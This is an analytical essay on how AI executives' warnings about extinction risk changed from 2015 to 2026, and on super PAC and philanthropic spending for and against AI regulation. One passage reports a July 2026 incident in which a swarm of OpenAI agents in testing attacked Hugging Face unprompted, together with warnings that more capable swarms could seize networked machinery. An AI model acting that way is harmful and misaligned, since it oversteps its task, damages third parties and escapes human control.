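On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it.

Besides Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, signed, as did two co-founders of Musk's company xAI. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer of Microsoft, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted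 that no leader of Meta had signed.

Many of the other signatories had no AI company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google, saying he wanted to speak freely. Bill McKibben, who has campaigned against fossil-fuel companies for decades, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, also signed. Neither is an expert on AI, so their signatures are weak evidence about the danger. But both knew how an industry behaves when it wants to mislead the public, and they were still willing to sign alongside the heads of AI companies.

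Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, first shared the statement with a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and it spread from there to the laboratories. Hendrycks told Roose that it was a "coming-out" for leaders who had until then voiced their concern only in private. If so, they had expressed more fear in private than in public, which counts against reading their warnings as hype. But Hendrycks was promoting his own statement, and he did not name any of these leaders.

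The sentence doesn't include a probability, a date, an account of how extinction would happen, or a request for a law or a pause. Hendrycks left these out to unite people who disagreed about remedies, and because he thought a list of 30 interventions would dilute the message. Leaving them out made the statement easy to sign. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 people had signed the open letter in favor of a six-month pause in training the largest models, but few of them worked at the leading laboratories. Most of the laboratories' leaders were willing to say that AI might kill everyone, but not to ask for a delay that would have been against their own interests.

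Amodei gave a reason for this only in 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have said what to do with the time. He argues that the models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone seriously or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment (whether an AI's goals match those of its makers) was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a reasonable argument against stopping in 2023, but it is also the one that a company in second or third place would have found most convenient, and an explanation given three years later can't settle which consideration weighed more.

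The executives proposed policies elsewhere. A week before the statement appeared, Altman and two colleagues called for cooperation among the leading developers, more technical research, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Altman had also said makers of the largest models should need a government licence.

### Optimism in 2023 and 2024

Altman's public language was already becoming milder. Early in 2023 he told investors that the bad outcome was "lights-out for all of us", a remark that Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* later traced to its source. On 16 May he testified to a Senate subcommittee, where Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted his 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity and suggested that he might have meant jobs. Altman answered the question about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who was also testifying,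 then told the senators that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not yet said what was. Altman replied that the industry could do the world significant harm, and said, "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

When a senator quoted his 2015 post about extinction to him, he chose vaguer words for his answer. Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement, which someone else had drafted, so he had not changed his mind since the post.

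By that November, however, Altman was telling an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." He thought the world was heading for the best version of itself so far. His September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, mentioned only one specific drawback, disruption to the labour market. In his newsletter, Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely compared these statements with the earlier ones and found a similar change of emphasis in Amodei, although Lovely thought Amodei was the most genuinely worried of the executives apart from Musk. In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay on how good life could be if AI went well, partly in answer to his reputation as a "doomer".

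Lovely attributes the change to the companies' growth, which gave their founders more investors, lawyers and regulators to reassure. He thinks the fear of regulation mattered most, but allows that the executives may instead have changed their minds as they watched the technology develop. Amodei's own explanation is that hardly anyone, whether they wanted faster progress or safety, had described a future worth working for. His essay on risk fifteen months later supports this explanation, since he presented it as the other half of the same argument. Altman's change is harder to explain this way. He went from calling AI the greatest threat to humanity to not mentioning the threat, and he was raising large amounts of money at the time.

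### The warnings of 2026

In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a "rite of passage" and would soon hold "almost unimaginable power", and that it was unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it. He wanted to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk. He thought some of the least sensible voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024 and had made a backlash certain. But he considered the backlash badly timed because "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

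OpenAI was still trying to calm people. That year a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house while carrying a document that police described as anti-AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told a newspaper afterwards that some of the public conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and that the industry had to explain the benefits better. Gizmodo noted that Altman had contributed a good deal to that conversation.

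The tone changed across the industry in the summer. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison soon reported 1,324. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. Some signatories worked for Meta, whose leaders had not signed the 2023 statement.

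They asked the American government to "support an international effort" to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In a passage that Reece (2026) reproduced, they wrote that society might need "the option to buy time". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stressed that the text contains no call for a stop or a pause.

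Fortune (2026) suggested that the signatories had worded the letter carefully because of the regulatory climate. Export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend its two strongest models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of another. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz inferred in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on his newsletter thezvi, that many employees were "terrified of what might happen next", though the letter's wording is much more reserved. The day after the letter came out, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

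Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next AI. He thought it had drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could outpace anyone's ability to understand the results. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI agents being tested attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over much of the world's internet-connected machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

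His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this would need government support, because the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate.
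- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that both sides comply.

This essay is less extreme than the headlines suggest. The harm Amodei forecasts most precisely in it is the economic damage from a botnet, which he puts at hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be a disaster, but humanity would survive it. He says the damage would grow as AI became more powerful, but he doesn't give a date or probability for this.

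Altman agreed in reply that frontier AI development needs to be paced, and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. He said the subject had occupied the company for weeks. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk then said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is close to the opposite of Amodei's proposal, because Amodei was concerned first with AI that companies use internally to build more AI.

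OpenAI's position had a similar tension. On 21 September it published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which proposes shared measurements, common rules for reporting incidents, and a way to fit national and international standards together. The first of the company's three main goals, listed at the top, is to get through the next period of progress by building an automated AI researcher, and then to use it to work on alignment.

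Two days later Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Amodei said AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he asked for agreements against using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. He also promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary.

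Altman told the council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He warned against both "blind optimism" and "doomerism", and said OpenAI would follow a middle path, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). His extinction warning was much plainer than what he had told the Senate three years earlier.

Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, drew a different lesson from the July attack on his company. He said it had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American ones were more restricted, and he thought the world needed open-source AI "more than ever". Yoshua Bengio agreed with the executives about the danger but told the council that "the race is not a law of nature", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. The United States opposed any global regulator.

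On 30 November both companies published again. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and safety thresholds that developers must meet before going further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) adds that the government could block models that failed the tests, and that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

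Amodei still regards a stop or a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes AI can be built safely. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "cosmic dice" and writes that with the right choices the risks can be "very small". He says Anthropic would stop if he came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism instead of arguing for it, and that he has to hold it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. The second complaint goes a little too far, because someone who thought disaster likely whatever he did might still prefer to build AI himself. But Mowshowitz is right that the essay's whole case for continuing rests on a claim that Amodei has not shown to be true. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, answered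 Amodei the same evening by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill for such a ban.

In OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose a limit on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman suggest comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. They say they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and they invite their rivals to make the same commitment.

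Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position" for him and added that he loved technological acceleration "but I love people more", in a message quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Brockman's position had changed more. Page Hedley, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, remembers presenting a plan in 2017 to avoid an arms race between AI companies, and Brockman returning each time to how the company could raise more money and win. Alexander takes this account from the *New Yorker*, and it rests on Hedley's memory of an old quarrel. The 2026 commitment is also easy to make for now, because OpenAI has not said what evidence would show that a system surrendered human control or who would decide.

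Anthropic and OpenAI were far larger in 2026 than in 2024, yet their leaders had resumed their warnings and sounded more alarmed. This does not fit the idea that founders fall silent as their companies grow. The leaders attribute the change to faster progress and to the events of July, both of which outsiders could see.

### The executives who do not warn

Lovely's catalogue from late 2024 records what the head of each Big Tech firm said. Most of them dismissed or avoided talk of extinction.

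Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches people at most kinds of work. He had sounded less certain in an interview that February, which a reader transcribed beneath Lovely's article. He said then that runaway AI would be "a real problem" and that the answer was to begin with uses in which people were unquestionably in charge. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and in December 2023 he said that AI tools were much more likely to save people than to destroy them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, promised shareholders astonishing benefits and said nothing about extinction. When a television interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation without answering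 the question.

Mark Zuckerberg has the longest record of dismissing the risk. In 2016 an interviewer asked him whether the fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he chose "more hysterical". By April 2024 he claimed only that nothing the industry would build in the next year came near to posing such risks. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings. He brought researchers, including Yann LeCun, and he worried that lawmakers would come to think companies like Facebook could do the world harm. This is the closest the AI record comes to the oil companies' behaviour in the 1980s, since an executive tried to quieten a warning because of what legislators might make of it. But nothing suggests that Zuckerberg's own scientists had told him the warning was correct, and LeCun, at least, thought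 it was wrong.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who compared AI to a microwave oven, told the same *New Yorker* writer in 2023 that he had never once worried about the technology. But at a public event described in the same profile, he said "no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop". Lovely couldn't tell whether Huang meant that AI would never learn without a human or that it should not be allowed to. If Huang meant the second, he agrees with much of what Amodei proposed three years later.

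Executives who are silent about extinction or optimistic about AI may still believe the risk is real. Pichai said on television in 2023 that the downside of AI was that "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing", and the programme's narrator took him to mean disinformation and fake images. Several people have reported that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, thinks AI might replace humanity and dismisses efforts to prevent this as "speciesist". Page has not said so in public, so these reports are hearsay.

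Microsoft's head joined the call for slower development in September 2026, but Huang, Zuckerberg and Bezos did not.

| Speaker | Early statement | Later statement | What he asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2013: debates the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky | November 2026: companies must slow down enough to develop AI safely | A law with tests, embedded evaluators and speed limits, but no pause |
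| Elon Musk, xAI | 2014: "our biggest existential threat" | September 2026: "Dario is right" | Oversight in 2014, a six-month pause in 2023, and in 2026 holding new capabilities back from release |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | February 2015: "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence | November 2026: society needs limits on how far AI surpasses people | Shared standards, with safeguards to match each threshold |
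| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | May 2023: signs the extinction statement | September 2026: agrees on the need to slow down | An international scientific panel like the one on climate |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | February 2023: runaway AI would be "a real problem" | September 2026: joins the call for slower development | In 2023, early uses in which people are clearly in charge |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 2016: fear of a takeover is "more hysterical" | April 2024: no such risk from the next year's models | Nothing specific to extinction |
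| Jeff Bezos, Amazon | 2018: the danger is "overhyped" | December 2023: AI is more likely to save people than destroy them | Nothing specific to extinction |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 2023: has never worried about AI | Autumn 2026: still dismisses the alarm | In 2023, a human in the loop when AI learns |

As a general description, "the industry warns" was false in 2024 and is about half true now. It fits the companies that train the leading models and, since September 2026, Microsoft. It doesn't fit Nvidia, which by late 2024 had traded places with Apple as the world's most valuable company, or the leaders of Meta and Amazon. The warnings are also narrower than the phrase suggests. In 2015 Altman doubted that humanity could survive superhuman machines at all, but he and Amodei now say that AI will be dangerous if companies build it too fast or too carelessly. A person who believes this can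 sell AI with a clear conscience, which would be hard for someone who believed what Altman said in 2015.

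## AI money spent on doubt and on alarm

### A forecast from 2018

Historians have studied the fight over global warming closely, but in 2018 almost nobody had studied the arguments over AI in the same way. In *October Newsletter*, Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, announced a paper that began this work. He asked whether companies might spread doubt about superintelligence (AI much smarter than people), as tobacco and oil companies had done about their own products.

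He separated two kinds of doubt by their purpose. Intellectual scepticism is an attempt to understand the subject better. Politicised scepticism is doubt expressed in public for another end, such as escaping regulation or protecting a research budget. One speaker can have both motives, and the same sentence can serve either, so an outsider will struggle to tell them apart. Historians could distinguish them in Exxon's case only because they had the company's internal papers.

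Baum found little politicised scepticism in 2018. The sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and most did not attack the researchers who were worried. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni quoted a comparison of Nick Bostrom with Donald Trump but later apologised. A survey of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence had found only two that dismissed the risk. Baum did see hints of politics among academics, who remembered that their field had lost its funding in the 1970s because of grand promises, and perhaps among executives such as Zuckerberg.

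He thought doubt would become more political if advanced AI made money, governments seriously threatened to regulate it, and the science stayed uncertain. In 2018 nobody knew how profitable the technology would be. By 2026 the industry was investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI infrastructure (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026). The threat of regulation had also become real. New York passed a law on the most powerful models in December 2025, and other states had their own laws. In a Gallup poll cited in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025), 80% of American adults wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development.

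The science of AI risk is as uncertain as Baum expected. Climate projections rest on physics and chemistry that anyone can demonstrate in a laboratory, whereas forecasts about superintelligence rest on ideas about intelligence that experts still dispute. Baum thought this would make doubt about AI unusually durable. It also gives AI companies less reason to pay for doubt. The oil industry planned to recruit and train its own scientists, but many computer scientists already think the fear of extinction is silly, and most of the sceptics Baum described had no apparent ties to industry. If AI companies turn out not to have paid for such opinions, that is weak evidence of good faith, because they could get them free.

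Baum also allowed that a company might do the opposite and express concern about superintelligence, to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for the environment. His forecast is hard to prove wrong because it covers both doubt and alarm. His description of 2018 is more useful because it gives a baseline for later spending.

### Leading the Future

Most of the industry's new political money has gone through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025. Super PACs are American committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture-capital firm has a large stake in OpenAI, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South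 Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

OpenAI says it has not funded the network. But the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) notes that OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly helped conceive it. So one of OpenAI's two most senior executives was warning the public that AI could end in disaster while the other was paying to keep regulation light.

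Leading the Future mostly bought advertisements that did not discuss AI, whereas an oil company in its position would have bought advertisements about the weakness of the evidence. It copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward friends and punish opponents with advertisements about whatever voters cared about. Leading the Future's first advertisement praised Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "Trump conservative", and its closest reference to AI was a phrase about technology investment.

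The network treated Alex Bores similarly. Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's AI law, ran for Congress in Manhattan on a programme that included independent testing of powerful models. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Its advertisements attacked him for working at Palantir, a data-analysis company, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's donors, co-founded Palantir. The donors presumably objected to Bores's law rather than his old employer, but viewers would not have learned that from the advertisements.

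The advertisements are closer to the oil companies' later strategy of fighting policies without denying the science than to industry-funded doubt, because they make no claim about the evidence. The network has also been accused of hiding where its money goes. Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, describes a complaint from the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, alleging that two of the network's committees passed over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence. The complaint concerns the people the network paid, not what they said.

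Bores lost the primary in June with 35% of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39%, although his supporters had more money than the network attacking him. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has had substantial backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by making him better known. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

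After that race both networks became cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) shows from federal records that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it on Bores, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Voters were angry about data centres and worried about their jobs, and candidates had little to gain from the industry's visible help.

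In November, 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed for Congress won, with two races still undecided, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Many of them held safe seats, which makes this record less impressive. In the most important competitive race the network entered, super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. The network also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the election for governor of Florida but came out in favour of the kind of state AI rules the network's donors oppose.

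Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Brockman dropped a plan to give a second $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. But poor election results may matter less to a group that mainly wants to stop laws, since a bill must pass both chambers and avoid a veto. The network's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

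### Campaigns against the people who warn

Leading the Future's non-profit arm, Build American AI, does more to shape opinion about AI itself. It does not have to name its donors. It has boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, and Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to collect their names, or about a dollar each. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, called the list "vaporware". (Transformer is not neutral here. Its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, takes money from some of the philanthropists who fund work on AI risk.)

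Build American AI has also paid social media influencers. According to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, citing a *Wired* investigation, marketing agencies offered $5,000 for a TikTok video about the danger of Chinese AI. In a suggested script, the speaker says she has just learned that China is trying to overtake America and might get her children's data. This campaign also uses fear, but it is fear of a competitor, which gives people a reason to build AI faster. It does not address whether AI itself is dangerous.

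*A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston, links the network to cruder attacks by several accounts that ridicule its opponents, including one called "Doomers are dumb". That account appeared on X ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers, and it switched from generic jokes to AI around the time the group started campaigning. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove who ran the account. Johnston has a stake in the dispute because he runs a watchdog group that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025.

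OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that year as part of its legal fight with Musk, to find out whether he or other competitors were paying its critics. That was a legitimate question in a lawsuit with Musk, but some recipients said they had no connection with him and that the demands were meant to intimidate them.

The idea that people warn about AI for money is older than any of these campaigns. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen wrote that professional AI-risk researchers are "paid to be doomers" and that readers should treat their statements accordingly. The Trump administration later took up a related theme and cast effective altruists as the enemy, Gold reports in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (2026). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money, and many of its members consider AI one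 of the worst dangers. Critics of the administration call this portrayal a distraction from the public's own growing worry about AI, Forlini notes in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026).

Baum's description of 2018 is therefore out of date. As he forecast, people who want less regulation now pay for campaigns and attack those who warn about AI. Nobody apologises as Etzioni did. However, the attacks are about motives and rarely about the evidence. The oil companies' critics were also accused of bad faith, but the industry's campaign centred on a scientific claim that its own researchers had contradicted.

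No comparable evidence has come out about AI's sceptics. Andreessen has argued publicly that an AI will not want to kill anyone because it is not alive and has no goals, and there is no sign that he privately believes otherwise. He may be wrong, and he would certainly profit if people believed him, but someone who says what he thinks is at least partly an intellectual sceptic by Baum's definition. Courts have not yet opened his files as they did the tobacco companies', so the comparison with Exxon remains incomplete.

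### Doubt about harms that have already happened

Technology companies act much more like oil companies when the harm is already happening and someone might sue. In March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube told a court that the evidence of addiction was too weak. Meta had itself gathered evidence of its products' effects. Court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025 describe a 2020 study, Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the study without publishing it. One employee worried that the company would look like the tobacco firms, which had known cigarettes were harmful and kept quiet.

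Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. That is possible, because people who volunteer to give up Facebook may expect to feel better without it. The plaintiffs' lawyers also chose which messages to quote. But a company would probably have published the opposite result, and the employee's comparison is striking because it came from inside the company.

AI companies have faced similar complaints. In 2020 Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of the Google employees who co-wrote it. She says Google fired her in the dispute that followed, and Google says it accepted her resignation. Reuters reported later that year that reviewers at the company had asked researchers to "strike a positive tone" in another paper. In 2025 *Wired* reported that an economist, Tom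 Cunningham, had left OpenAI after complaining that its economic research was turning into advocacy. The magazine also reported that the company had grown reluctant to publish work on AI's harm to jobs. OpenAI defended the research as rigorous.

These cases concern bias, energy use and employment. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is the nearest equivalent for catastrophe. They wrote that AI companies know a good deal about the risks but have only weak obligations to share what they know. A few weeks earlier, journalists had revealed that OpenAI made departing staff promise never to criticise it or risk losing their shares, and the company had to release them from the promise. This shows that OpenAI was willing to buy silence, but not that it had a particular finding to hide, and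 the letter did not describe one.

Companies may also influence what outsiders choose to study. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared the technology industry's gifts to universities with the tobacco industry's. They looked at computer scientists at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that almost 70% of new American AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Academics who need a company's money, data or computers have a reason to avoid questions that would annoy it.

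That worry is sensible, but the funding is poor evidence of a campaign to deny the risk of catastrophe. A grant for computer vision has nothing to do with extinction, and some recipients have become among the industry's harshest critics. Industry money has supported people on both sides of the argument. Geoffrey Hinton worked for Google for a decade before he began to warn about AI, and Yann LeCun dismissed such warnings while Meta paid his salary.

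The difference between the two kinds of harm may be timing. A parent whose child became addicted to an app can take the company to court, where any admission will cost it money. Nobody can sue over an extinction that has not happened, so a company can talk about that risk freely, at least until a legislature acts on what it says.

### Who pays for the warnings

In 2015, GiveWell found only small budgets for work on AI risk. Its offshoot, Open Philanthropy, then became the field's largest regular funder, and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Stephen McAleese estimated in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) that it had spent about $336 million on AI safety since 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has given many millions more. The largest single gift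 came from Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In 2021, he gave the Future of Life Institute tokens then worth about $665 million.

Several of these donors have close ties to the companies whose product they fear. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant page disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei are now married. She is Anthropic's president, and he has worked there since 2025. Tallinn invested in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, in which Moskovitz also invested.

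Critics argue that this money manufactured the issue. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, calculated in 2023 that donors linked to effective altruism had put half a billion dollars into organisations concerned with AI's existential risk. *Politico* reported the same year that Open Philanthropy was paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. The critics say legislators heard more about extinction than about discrimination or surveillance because a few billionaires could pay to put the subject in front of them. Some of those billionaires also owned shares in companies that strict licensing might protect.

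Part of this is true. Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety more than $5 million before the centre published the extinction statement. Without such grants, there would have been fewer institutes and researchers and probably no statement, and the public would have heard less about the danger. But warnings of any kind need funding, and a subject can be important even if it would get little attention without grants.

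The funders reply that they gave money because the problem was neglected. Open Philanthropy's stated method was to look for serious problems that other donors were ignoring, and in 2015 almost nobody was funding work on AI risk. Tallinn has said that he invests in AI companies partly to displace investors who care less about safety, and partly to have a voice inside the companies. Moskovitz has moved his Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle so that he will not profit from them personally. This removes most of his financial motive, though his philanthropy will still have more money if Anthropic succeeds.

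It mattered little who paid for the study of Exxon's forecasts, because anyone could check the forecasts against the temperature record. No such record exists for superintelligence, so readers who want to know how likely a catastrophe is must rely more heavily on researchers' judgement and have more reason to ask who pays them.

Anthropic sells AI, so its donations bear directly on the question. In February 2026, it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the non-profit side of the Public First network. It argued that vast sums were going to groups opposed to regulation and that good rules would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". In July it announced another $20 million, describing the gift as one way to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate", which is close to what the critics accuse the funders of doing. The posts discuss biological weapons, cyberattacks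 and models that escape their users' control, but neither mentions extinction.

According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026), critics say Anthropic wants regulation because it would hinder competitors, while the company says its concern is sincere. Anthropic gave both gifts to Public First Action on the condition that the money not influence elections. The condition has less effect than it appears to, because the group also supports two committees that back candidates, according to CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*. If Anthropic pays for the group's lobbying and education, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Amodei has also given $1 million himself.

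Public First Action has other large donors besides Anthropic. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) puts the total at more than $80 million by the end of June, only $20 million of it from Anthropic. The public does not know who gave much of the rest, which should embarrass a group that campaigns for transparency from AI companies. Its attacks on "Big Tech" are also odd, because the one donor it had disclosed was valued at $380 billion.

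Public First's election advertisements were no more candid than its rival's. One in Utah opened by telling voters that President Trump had said their congresswoman, Celeste Maloy, would never let them down, although she had proposed a bill on AI and nuclear risks. Both networks seem to have concluded that campaigning on AI risk was a poor way to win votes, yet two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

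### The sums

The published totals are hard to compare because they count different things, and several of them overlap.

| Source of the money | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Over $140 million | What the network said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised |
| Leading the Future | Over $75 million | What it had raised by June 2026, in a tally of federal filings |
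| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | Spending on the midterms |
| Meta | $65 million | Planned spending on state politics through two super PACs |
| Public First | Over $63 million | Spending on the midterms, by its own count |
| Public First Action | Over $80 million | Money raised by June 2026 for all its work |
| Anthropic | $40 million | Two gifts to Public First Action, not for use in elections |
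| Open Philanthropy | About $336 million | Estimated grants for AI safety from 2015 to 2023, including technical research |
| Vitalik Buterin | About $665 million | One gift to the Future of Life Institute, at its value on paper |

Leading the Future has announced much more money than its filings show. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported the group's claim of $140 million, but two months later WYSU (2026) gave OpenSecrets' figure of just over $75 million. The network is known to have spent $54 million and ended the election with a little more than $20 million, for a total of about $74 million, which fits the filings. The rest of the $140 million may have been pledges that donors never paid, or money that went to the non-profit arm, which doesn't report to the same agency. Whichever explanation is right, the larger number helps a group that hopes to frighten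 politicians.

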